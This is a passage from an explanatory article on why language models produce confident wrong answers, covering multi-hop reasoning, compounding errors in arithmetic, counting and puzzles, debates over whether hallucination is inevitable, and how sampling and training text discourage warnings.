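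In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, researchers could read the bridge entity at the end of the first hop in 46% of cases, whether or not the final answer was right. The entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the answer was right and at layer 11.9 when it was wrong. They could read the final answer at the last word in 74% of the successful cases and 40% of the failures. So the model often retrieved the first fact but failed to use it.

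Biran and colleagues suggest that the bridge entity sometimes appears only after the layers that hold the second fact. The timing evidence is mixed, because in two of the six models they tested, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in failures than in successes.

A second experiment, called back-patching, tests the idea more directly. The researchers ran a failed query, copied the vector at one position from a later layer, and ran the query again with that vector inserted at an earlier layer. This let the model use its lower layers a second time. The method could correct between 32% and 66% of failures, depending on the model and the position.

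These figures are upper estimates because the researchers counted a query as repaired if any combination of layers worked, and nobody would know in advance which combination to use. But the repaired answers came from the model's existing weights, so the weights already contained the necessary knowledge, and the model failed to use it in a single pass.

### Facts learned separately

Balesni and colleagues ruled out memorised answers by training four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on the marriages and birthplaces of fictional people. For example, Russ was married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. For 450 such pairs of facts, the training data also included two-hop questions with answers. For another 243 pairs, it included only the single facts.

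The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly, and they could usually combine them if they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, they did no better than chance on the 243 pairs whose two-hop questions they hadn't seen.

The researchers then checked whether the facts were in the wrong layers. They trained Llama 3 8B to store the first facts in its lower layers and the second facts in higher ones, but accuracy stayed near chance. If order were the only problem, facts stored in random layers would be in the right order about half the time, and this training should have fixed the rest. Training the model to represent the bridge entity at a middle layer didn't help either.

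Llama 3 8B could answer some of the questions directly if both facts had appeared in the same training document, or if the prompt listed them. It could also sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, after learning that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes name Scala's creator, Martin Odersky. Average accuracy on such questions was about 20%, compared with about 65% when the researchers asked for the real fact alone. No text could have linked the fictional person to Odersky, so these correct answers are good evidence that the model combined the two facts.

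Balesni and colleagues suspect that models represent the bridge entity differently when it is an answer than when it is the subject of a question. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found support for a similar explanation in an eight-layer transformer trained from scratch on made-up symbols. The model learned every individual fact, but its two-hop training examples used only some of them. It could eventually answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in those examples, but it stayed near chance if that fact had appeared only on its own.

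The difference came from what the upper layers had learned. When a question needs only one fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers convert it into an output token, so the upper layers are not trained to look up that fact from a bridge entity. Zhang and colleagues made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four and sent the vectors through the network twice, so that the second hop could use the same weights as the first. The model then succeeded on all types of two-hop questions.

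### Recent models without written working

Newer models are better at two-hop questions, though still unreliable. Greenblatt of Redwood Research tested a range of models for *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026). A typical question was which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Greenblatt chose facts that rarely appear together and designed the questions so that always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

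OpenAI's GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions right. The table shows results for two later models, both of which now have successors. In the "filler" columns, the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question.

| Model | Two hops (%) | Two hops, filler (%) | Three hops (%) | Three hops, filler (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |
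| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |

The counting, like the rows of dots in the parity experiment, contains no intermediate results, but it still helped considerably. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions, even with the extra tokens.

The results for Gemini 3 Pro are less certain because users cannot turn off its reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's reply and marked a response wrong if it included reasoning. There is still a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without the provider showing it.

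Retrieving several facts at once is much easier for these models than retrieving them in sequence. Claude Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of questions right when it had to add two numerical facts, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death. When it had to name the element whose atomic number equalled the sum, which adds one more lookup, its accuracy fell to 7.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 89.0% to 36.0%.

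Combining facts is also much easier when the model doesn't have to recall them. Greenblatt tested Opus 4.5 with prompts that listed every possible input and output for each hop. When the prompt repeated the question and the lists, the model answered all two-hop and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75% of four-hop questions. This task is close to the one in the composition theorem, but the lists are far too short for the theorem to apply.

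### What the wrong answers look like

A common mistake is to stop after the first hop. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports testing three small models on 20 two-hop questions. The models could recall nearly all the single facts but answered only 11 or 12 of the combined questions correctly in their first wording. When asked for the capital of Hamlet's country, a model might answer "Denmark". A reader would probably notice this error because Denmark is not a capital.

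Mistakes in the second hop can be harder to spot. If a model gives the wrong city as the birthplace of someone's spouse, the answer is still a city, and a reader has to know who the spouse is to check it. In the experiment with invented marriages, Llama 3 8B gave the correct city about as much probability as a city taken from a different question, which a reader could not tell from a city name alone.

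Most of these experiments cannot show whether a model would have warned the user. Balesni and colleagues, for example, told the models to give only the answer. Peng and colleagues give a few examples, from tests in or before January 2024, in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard were free to reason step by step. The three models gave 18 answers to six short puzzles about directions, ages and family relationships. Two of these answers were "Not enough information", both to puzzles that did have an answer. "Not enough information" was the correct answer to two other puzzles, but all three models answered "Yes" to both.

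## Long chains of dependent steps

A two-hop question needs only one intermediate result, but adding two 50-digit numbers or solving a puzzle in 255 moves needs many, and most of them depend on earlier ones. Even when each step is easy for a model, a single mistake usually makes the final answer wrong.

### How small errors compound

Suppose a model gets each step wrong with probability p, independently of the other steps. The probability that it gets n steps in a row right is

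(1 − p)ⁿ

Dziri and colleagues applied the same formula to the rows of a long product. The table shows the chance of completing a chain without a mistake at two error rates.

| Steps | 1% error rate | 0.1% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.0% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.5% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 60.6% |

A model with a 1% error rate seems reliable over ten steps but almost never completes 500.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula round to find the number of steps a model can complete with a chosen probability s:

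n ≈ ln s / ln(1 − p)

For a 50% chance of completing the whole chain, this gives a length of 69 steps at an error rate of 1% per step and 693 steps at 0.1%. Improving single-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% therefore makes the achievable chain ten times longer, though the gain looks tiny on a test of single steps.

The formula assumes that the model never corrects a mistake. Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, sometimes do. If a model corrected nine out of ten of its errors, a 1% error rate would effectively fall to 0.1%, and its chance of completing 500 steps would rise from 0.7% to about 61%.

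The formula also assumes the same error rate at every step, but in practice the rate can rise as the chain gets longer.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The model didn't need to recall any facts or make a plan. Most models got the first turn right almost every time without writing out any steps, but the best of them, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

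Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. This could have happened because the text was getting longer or because it contained more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these explanations, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with their own and varied how many were wrong. When all the earlier answers were right, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the researchers inserted, the more often the same models got turn 100 wrong.

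Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to predict likely text, because another wrong answer is a likely continuation of a series of wrong answers. Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, which may be why. For models without reasoning, deleting the earlier turns helped, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

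Errors can also be related because they share a cause. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) used about 200,000 prompts to test Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list. All three models could reason before answering. The formula (1 − p)ⁿ, which assumes independent errors, fitted the results poorly.

Raju and Netrapalli propose that a model's attention weights are always slightly off, and that these small deviations add up over the length of the text. The model writes a wrong token when the accumulated deviation passes a threshold. Accuracy then depends on the length of the task, c, and on two numbers that the researchers fit to the data. One is a noise rate, r. The other, q, is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. When q is 2, their formula simplifies to

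accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

We can compare this with independent errors by choosing r so that both formulas give a 50% chance of success at 69 steps. Raju and Netrapalli's formula then gives almost 100% at 10 steps, 28% at 100 and 1.3% at 500. Accuracy stays close to perfect for longer and then drops more steeply, which could look like a sudden loss of ability even though the noise rate never changes.

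Their formula matched most of the results well but failed completely in one case. It has two adjustable numbers instead of one, so it should fit somewhat better than (1 − p)ⁿ anyway. The proposed cause is also a simplification, and the researchers did not observe it directly inside the models.

### Adding long numbers

Adding two numbers is a simple chain, because each column needs only two digits and a carry. In the Google study *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B on sums of two numbers with the same number of digits. They used 100 random sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits and told the models to write just the answer. They also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with the ability to run code.

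Without code, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew. Most models already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. Some errors were obvious, because certain models often wrote answers far longer than the true sum, occasionally by thousands of digits. But most were of two less obvious kinds.

In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways. For example, 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but a model that shifts the first number one place to the left adds 5,555,550 and 123,456 and gets 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched the sum with one number shifted by up to ten places.

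A close-carry error happens next to a column that adds up to 9, just too little to need a carry, or 10, just enough to need one. In 11 + 19, the ones column adds up to 10, so a model that misses the carry starts its answer with 2 instead of 3. When a column adds up to 9, the mistake is to carry a 1 anyway. As in multiplication, the model has to work out each carry before it writes the column that the carry comes from.

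| Model | Share of errors that were misalignments or close carries (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9 |
| GPT-5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5 |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers. Misalignment seems to result partly from how models split numbers into tokens. GPT-5, like GPT-4, splits digits into threes from the left, and it was more accurate when the length was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter token at the end. But models that read one digit at a time made more misalignment errors overall, so splitting numbers into single digits would not remove the problem.

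The close-carry errors fitted the compounding formula fairly well. Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 close-carry columns, which were typically about 75 digits long. For each model, they set p, the chance of a mistake at each close carry, to match its overall error rate on these sums. If errors are independent, the chance that the first mistake comes after exactly i correct close carries is p(1 − p)ⁱ. The positions of the first mistake were often close to this prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B, but several models made fewer mistakes at the last close carry than the formula predicts.

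This is consistent with the poor fit that Raju and Netrapalli found, because the carry analysis leaves out misalignments, where one mistake can change most of the answer. It covers only sums that the model got right or got wrong through a close carry.

A close-carry error usually changes very few digits, which makes it hard to spot in a 75-digit answer. The prompt requested just the answer, which also discouraged any warning.

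When it could run code, Gemini 2.5 Pro usually added the numbers with a short Python program and was far more accurate, although it still made some mistakes. Sometimes it did not run any code, and sometimes it ran the code but copied the result incorrectly.

### Counting identical items

A model adding two numbers can look back at the digits of each column, but when it counts identical items, nothing in the text shows how many it has counted so far. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, gave 205 models strings of a repeated symbol, such as the letter "a" separated by commas, and asked how many symbols each string contained. They started with short strings and tried every length in turn.

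A model's counting capacity here means the length up to which it gives the exact count more often than not. The estimate is the point that best divides the model's answers into a mostly right stretch and a later, mostly wrong one, so an isolated early mistake does not determine the result.

The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Sonnet 5 reached 89 and Claude Fable 5 reached 317. Over successive years of model releases, the median grew only 1.6-fold, while the amount of text models accept grew about 80-fold.

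Capacity also depends on which symbols are used. One model could count to 89 when the letters were separated by commas, but only to 19 when they were separated by section signs (§). In a test of 16 models with 11 formats, differences between models accounted for 77% of the variation in capacity (measured on a logarithmic scale), and the format alone accounted for 6%.

The models lost count abruptly. Accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% over about a tenth of the model's counting capacity, or roughly five items for a model that can count to 50. Independent errors would produce a much slower decline. At a 1% error rate per step, accuracy would drop below 80% after about 22 steps and below 20% only after about 160.

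Many wrong counts were off by one to five. On longer strings, some were off by a round amount, such as exactly 100 too high or too low, or 50 too low. Others were round numbers that had little to do with the true count. In one test, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave 47 wrong answers beyond its capacity, and 32 were exactly 100 too low, so their last two digits were right. Like the wrong products with correct last digits, these answers look like the result of careful counting.

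Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off. The median change in capacity was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens. Some models gained or lost a lot of capacity.

Dai and Fan's explanation is that a written note helps only if the model can connect it to a place in the text. The note "40 so far" does not identify which of several hundred identical letters was the fortieth. In a task that involved following four objects through a series of swaps, each swap was a distinct event that the model could find again. Reasoning let 12 of 13 models handle longer histories in that task, and the median improvement across all 13 was a factor of 4.6.

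Some information about the count remains inside a model after its answers go wrong. In six open models, Dai and Fan could estimate the count from the activations in an early layer. When the true count exceeded the model's capacity, this estimate kept rising with it, though more slowly, while the estimate from the last layer fell.

### When one line of working is too hard

Writing out the working usually helps a lot when each step written down has a clear meaning. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six when they had to answer directly. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 managed 384, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. All of these models now have successors.

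But the model still has to produce each line of its working with the computation available for that line. Kasliwal (2026), in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, provides a clear example. Kasliwal trained six-layer transformers to write out the steps of arithmetic problems. For 983 × 43, one of them split the numbers into 900 + 80 + 3 and 40 + 3, and then correctly worked out all six partial products:

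36,000, 2,700, 3,200, 240, 120 and 9

The model then had to add the partial products on the next line. It wrote 43,992 instead of the correct total, 42,269, and repeated the wrong total as its final answer. The working looks thorough, and anyone who checked only the partial products would find no mistake.

Kasliwal argues that adding as many as nine numbers at once requires more computation than a six-layer network can do in a single forward pass, and suggests replacing the one long line with several short ones that each add two numbers: 36,000 + 2,700 = 38,700, then 38,700 + 3,200 = 41,900, and so on.

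Kasliwal did not test this remedy, and it might not be enough. The same model got 93.4% of sums right with two- and three-digit numbers, the lengths used in its addition training, but got all 486 sums with four-digit numbers wrong. Adding the partial products of 983 × 43 in pairs involves numbers with up to five digits, so inadequate training on long numbers could explain the wrong sum just as well as a lack of depth. The tokeniser also splits four-digit numbers irregularly, which may have contributed.

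Long division offers some evidence that smaller steps help. Kasliwal's first method required the model to guess large parts of the quotient, and accuracy stayed low. With a new method, the model found the quotient one digit at a time. To divide 3,024 by 6, for example, it first divides 30 by 6, then brings down the 2, and then the 4. Accuracy on 25 problems rose from 4% to 56%. In a larger test, the model correctly solved 86.7% of 300 problems with one-digit divisors. Kasliwal changed the order of the training material at the same time, so the new method may not explain all of the improvement.

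### Reasoning models on long puzzles

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, started a public argument about how reasoning models fail on long problems. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini on four puzzles of adjustable size.

In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping coloured checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

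The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked each one. Accuracy fell to almost zero as the puzzles grew. In Tower of Hanoi, this collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near the collapse, the models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles became harder, though they usually had plenty of tokens left. Including the solution method in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had basic limitations in reasoning and in following exact procedures.

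In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token output limit fits a 12-disk solution but not a 13-disk one. Lawsen also cited a replication in which a model cut its list short with the words "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

Output limits cannot explain the failures at eight disks. Lawsen acknowledges that most models collapsed before nine disks, well within the limit. In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks and reported that, with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255.

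Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the role of output length by having Gemini 2.5 Pro solve Tower of Hanoi in short stages, each starting where the previous one ended. The model no longer had to write the whole solution in one reply, but its success rate still dropped at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. In most of these trials, they made legal moves back and forth and never finished the puzzle.

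Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was more damaging. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the original tests included such cases and scored every attempt as a failure. Lawsen suggested that models lost marks for correctly recognising that these puzzles were impossible, but gave no figures on how often this happened. Shojaee and colleagues later left out the impossible puzzles and argued that their conclusion still held, because most models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

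Not all reasoning models show that early failure. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, and Gemini 2.5 Pro easily solved those with a two-person boat. It also reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which takes up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where few sequences of moves lead to a solution. The number of moves is therefore a poor way to compare the difficulty of different puzzles.

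Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models did this with high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm conclusions. Shojaee and colleagues point out that such programs probably appear in the training data, so writing one doesn't show that a model can carry out the steps itself. Both sides may be right, because a model can know the method and still be unable to follow it reliably for 255 moves. Sinha and colleagues take this view, which would explain why including the method in the prompt didn't help.

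The compounding formula explains part of the collapse. If a model got 2.5% of its moves wrong, it would make its first mistake at move 40 on average and have a 0.2% chance of completing an eight-disk puzzle. But at that rate it would solve the five-disk puzzle only 46% of the time, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. The error rate per move must therefore rise with puzzle size. This is consistent with Claude making more than 100 correct moves before its first mistake with ten disks, but fewer than 50 with twelve.

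Random token sampling does not explain the collapse either. When Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always pick the most probable token, it solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18.2% under normal sampling.

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends these tests to newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro, using nine families of puzzles. It likewise describes small errors in Tower of Hanoi compounding until the model can no longer keep track of the puzzle.

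### Missing answers and wrong answers

A list of 255 moves with a mistake at move 40 is a confident wrong answer because it looks like a complete solution. A list that ends with "I'll stop here" also scores zero, but it is openly incomplete.

Yang and Hou (2026) counted these outcomes separately in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*. They gave 150 maths problems to three Qwen models and two DeepSeek models, with a limit of 2,048 tokens per reply. Reasoning mode was off, but the prompt asked for a derivation followed by a final answer. The Qwen models ran out of tokens before giving a final answer in 49 of 450 replies, compared with 5 of 300 for the DeepSeek models.

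The models' scores don't separate wrong answers from unfinished replies. An automatic scorer marked 77 of the Qwen replies as not correct, but 49 of them had run out of tokens before reaching an answer. It marked 75 of the DeepSeek replies as not correct, and all but five of those had finished or at least given an answer. The two groups would therefore need different remedies, because extra tokens can help a model finish an answer but don't correct one it has already given. When Yang and Hou raised the limit to 8,192 tokens, all five unfinished DeepSeek replies reached a final answer, and the scorer marked three right and two wrong.

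Some of the answers the scorer rejected were probably right. Yang and Hou had three other language models review 164 rejected answers, most of them from DeepSeek, and all three judged 118 of them to be correct. These reviewers may share some of the same mistakes, but the result suggests that a count of confident wrong answers can be far too high if the scorer rejects correct answers in an unfamiliar form.

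Giving a model more tokens does not always produce an answer. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) describes a reasoning model's attempt at an 18-disk Tower of Hanoi with an extra rule that the number of moves for each disk must follow the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on). This is impossible because the minimum number of moves doubles from each disk to the next smaller one, faster than the Fibonacci numbers grow. The model correctly wrote that the problem might be impossible, but then wrote that it might be missing an insight and repeated the same sentence over and over.

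## Why the model prints an answer instead of a warning

Some researchers argue that the limit on computation makes hallucinations inevitable. Hallucinations are plausible but false statements from a language model, including all confident wrong answers. If they were inevitable, no training could teach a model to replace all its wrong answers with warnings.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, base their argument on the number of operations a model performs to process a prompt. For a prompt of N tokens, each represented by d numbers, attention takes on the order of N²d operations, whatever the prompt is about. In their test, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct performed 109,243,372,873 operations on a 17-token prompt, whether the prompt asked it to explain renewable energy or solve an equation.

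Sikka and Sikka combine this with the time hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965. The theorem shows that computers can solve more problems when they have substantially more time. For example, a program can solve some problems in about n³ steps that no program can solve in about n². They conclude that a model will "unavoidably hallucinate" if its prompt contains a task of complexity n³ or higher, where n is smaller than N. Their examples include multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers) and checking that a route through n cities is the shortest. With 20 cities, there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes to compare. They add that a second model cannot in general check the first one's work, because checking may take as long as solving.

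This conclusion is much too broad. The theorem proves that some problems need more than n² steps, but it doesn't show that any particular task is one of them. Mathematicians have known since 1969 how to multiply matrices in fewer than n³ steps. Dynamic programming, a standard method, solves the 20-city problem in roughly 420 million steps without comparing every route.

The conclusion also covers easy tasks, such as multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices, which takes eight multiplications. The claim also fails for larger matrices, because the prompt has to list their entries. Two n × n matrices fill at least 2n² tokens, so N² is at least 4n⁴, which is more than the n³ multiplications the standard method takes. Sikka and Sikka also write that a model cannot give the number of strings of k tokens that a set of n tokens allows, because listing them would take too long. But the number is nᵏ, which can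 be calculated without listing the strings.

Counting operations is a poor way to predict what a model can do in one pass. Geva, who worked with Biran on two-hop questions, told Communications of the ACM that nothing pushes a model to find a fact in fewer layers. Bigger models tend to use the first half of their layers to retrieve a single fact, however many layers they have.

The limit also applies to each token, not to the whole answer, so a model can do more computation by writing out its working. Sikka and Sikka doubt that this helps because each token of reasoning is subject to the same limit, though they call their view intuitive and promise a more rigorous analysis. They are right about the limit, but the total computation grows with each token. Merrill and Sabharwal's result on polynomially many written steps covers tasks of complexity n³.

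Sikka and Sikka also argue that models cannot write enough tokens for many complex tasks. This is a better argument, at least for tasks such as Tower of Hanoi. They cite Apple's results on that puzzle as support, but those results are weak evidence of a token shortage because most models failed while well under the token limit.

A model that can use a calculator only has to copy the numbers correctly to get a product. Sikka and Sikka accept that several models working together can do more than one model can, and they mention composite systems as a possible remedy.

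Even when a task is too large, their argument shows only that the model cannot compute the right answer, not that it must give a wrong one. The model could write "I cannot compute this reliably" without solving the task. A crude rule would often be enough, such as declining to multiply 15-digit numbers without writing out the steps. Recognising a 15-digit number takes far less computation than multiplying it by another.

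Deciding exactly which tasks are too hard might itself be too hard, so a cautious model would sometimes decline a question it could have answered. These refusals would make it less useful, but they are not hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. It describes a system with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, which replies "I don't know" to everything else.

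Sikka and Sikka don't discuss this option. They also use "hallucination" unusually broadly, to include answers that happen to be correct even though the model didn't carry out the task properly.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, a paper that the AAAI conference published in 2026, argue for inevitability in a different way. They describe three boundaries:

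- For any list of models, someone can define a set of correct answers that every model on the list gets wrong somewhere. The proof takes each model's most probable answer to one question and defines the truth as anything else.
- No program can determine, for every possible computer program, whether it will eventually stop. A language model cannot do it either.
- A model of finite size cannot store unlimited amounts of random detail.

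None of these boundaries comes from the limit on computation per token. Ordinary programs can solve multiplication, two-hop questions and Tower of Hanoi. Shi and colleagues argue that a chain of thought cannot cross their boundaries. This is true of problems that no program can solve, but it gives no reason to expect failure on long multiplication. Their experiments measure how well a small model recalls invented scientific facts, so they don't test this either. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) warns against drawing practical conclusions too quickly from proofs like the one about lists of models.

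Shi and colleagues also undercut their own claim. In one example, they count a refusal as a failure to complete the task. But they later recommend that future systems estimate each task's complexity and decline tasks beyond their abilities, which they call "principled abstention". A system that did this could reach its limits without hallucinating.

### What sampling hides

Models can therefore give a warning, but they rarely do. One reason is how software turns probabilities into text.

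Suppose a model writes the product of 4,837 and 6,259 one digit at a time. Suppose also that, if all the digits so far are right, it gives the correct next digit a probability of 0.99 in the first two and last two places and 0.3 in the four middle places. These probabilities are invented, but the middle digits were also the hardest in the multiplication experiments. The last row shows what the software might print in one run.

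| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct digit | 3 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| Probability of the correct digit | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Printed digit | 3 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 8 | 3 |

The probability that the whole number is correct is

0.99⁴ × 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.0078

This is about one chance in 130. The model's uncertainty is in how it spreads probability over the possible digits at each place. In the third place, for instance, it gives 0.3 to the correct digit, 2, and divides the other 0.7 among the nine wrong ones. But sampling picks a single digit, and the 6 in 30,619,283 looks just as definite as the 3 at the start. Developers can record the probabilities and use them to look for errors, but someone reading the answer in a chat window usually sees only the number.

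Always choosing the most probable digit would not reveal the uncertainty either. If the other digits share the remaining probability equally, each gets about 0.08, so the model would print the correct product every time. If one wrong digit had a probability of 0.35, the model would print the same wrong product every time. The output would look equally certain in both cases.

Asking a model the same question several times can expose uncertainty that a single definite answer doesn't show. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They also asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and over ten trials the model answered 2 or 3, although the word has only one.

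The order of the digits may also make a warning less likely. In the invented example, the first digit is almost certain, so there is no reason to hedge at that token. The model becomes uncertain at the third digit, in the middle of a number, where ordinary text nearly always continues with another digit. To begin with "roughly 30 million", the model would have to predict its uncertainty about the later digits before writing the first one.

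A spread of probabilities does not always reflect uncertainty about the facts. The model may divide its probability between "The" and "It" at the start of a sentence because both are good ways to begin. A simple rule that turned every uncertain token into a warning would therefore also flag choices of wording.

### What the training text leaves out

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a huge collection of mostly human text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. Further training, called post-training, makes the model more useful as an assistant.

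Human text seldom shows all the work behind a result. Someone who writes "4,837 × 6,259 = 30,274,783" has usually worked out the product on paper or with a calculator. People who couldn't work it out would probably not write the line at all. The training text therefore almost always has a number after an equals sign, however hard the calculation was. A model that imitates this text will learn to write a number there too, even though it may have only a few forward passes to compute it.

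This argument is based on how people write and is difficult to test directly, but a proof by Kalai and colleagues shows how such a habit could arise. In their mathematical model, each question has one arbitrary answer, and the training text sometimes contains that answer and sometimes contains "I don't know". Their learner repeats every answer it has seen. If it hasn't seen the answer to a question, it outputs "I don't know" as often as that response appears for the question in the training text, and otherwise guesses at random.

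This learner writes "I don't know" as often as the people who wrote its training text did, whether or not it can work out the answer. If they wrote it 5% of the time, the learner will guess the other 95% of the time. If people almost never write "I don't know" after an equals sign, a similar learner would almost always write a number there.

Kalai and colleagues give another example that is closer to an over-budget task. The training text contains questions of the form "What is the decryption of h?", where h is a coded message, and always gives the correct answer. The people who wrote these answers had the secret key, but the model doesn't. If the code is secure, a model that imitates the text closely will give a wrong decryption almost every time, even though "I don't know" would count as valid. Similarly, the person who wrote down a long product had a calculator or paper. The comparison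 is imperfect because breaking a secure code is hard for any computer, while a long product is hard only for a model that has to answer at once.

### Errors that begin in pretraining

These examples belong to a broader theory about why base models make errors even when every statement in their training data is true. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a valid answer with the apparently easier task of recognising one. In their recognition test, half the examples are valid and half are randomly chosen errors. They treat the language model as a classifier that accepts an answer if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. They then prove that

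error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The error rate is how often the model generates a false answer. The misclassification rate is how often it fails the recognition test. V is the number of valid answers and E is the number of plausible false ones. For a birthday question, V is 2 (the correct date and "I don't know") and E is 364, so V/E is very small.

The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. δ is the difference between how often the model and the training text produce answers above the threshold. It should be small after pretraining, because otherwise the model could predict the text better just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down, and training would normally make that change.

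A calibrated base model must make errors if it cannot distinguish true answers from false ones. A base model that output "I don't know" every time would make no errors, but it would predict human text very poorly. This is why Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives several reasons why a model might fail the recognition test. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, base models should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. Errors can also come from false statements in the data or from questions unlike those in training.

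Over-budget tasks fit best in the category Kalai and colleagues call "poor models", which covers both limits of the architecture and failures of training. Their example of an architectural limit is a trigram model, an old type of language model that predicts each word from only the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence starting with "He" with "his mind". The previous two words are "out of" in both cases, so the model must get at least half of these completions wrong.

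Counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" is a more modern example. DeepSeek-R1 counts letters reliably by spelling out the word, and it used a 377-token chain of thought for this question. Kalai and colleagues suggest that written reasoning helps R1 overcome the way the tokeniser splits the word, into D, EEP, SEE and K. But DeepSeek built R1 on the same base model as DeepSeek-V3, so the case also shows how much a model can gain from extra forward passes. V3's wrong answers contained no sign that the question needed those extra passes.

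### How grading rewards a guess

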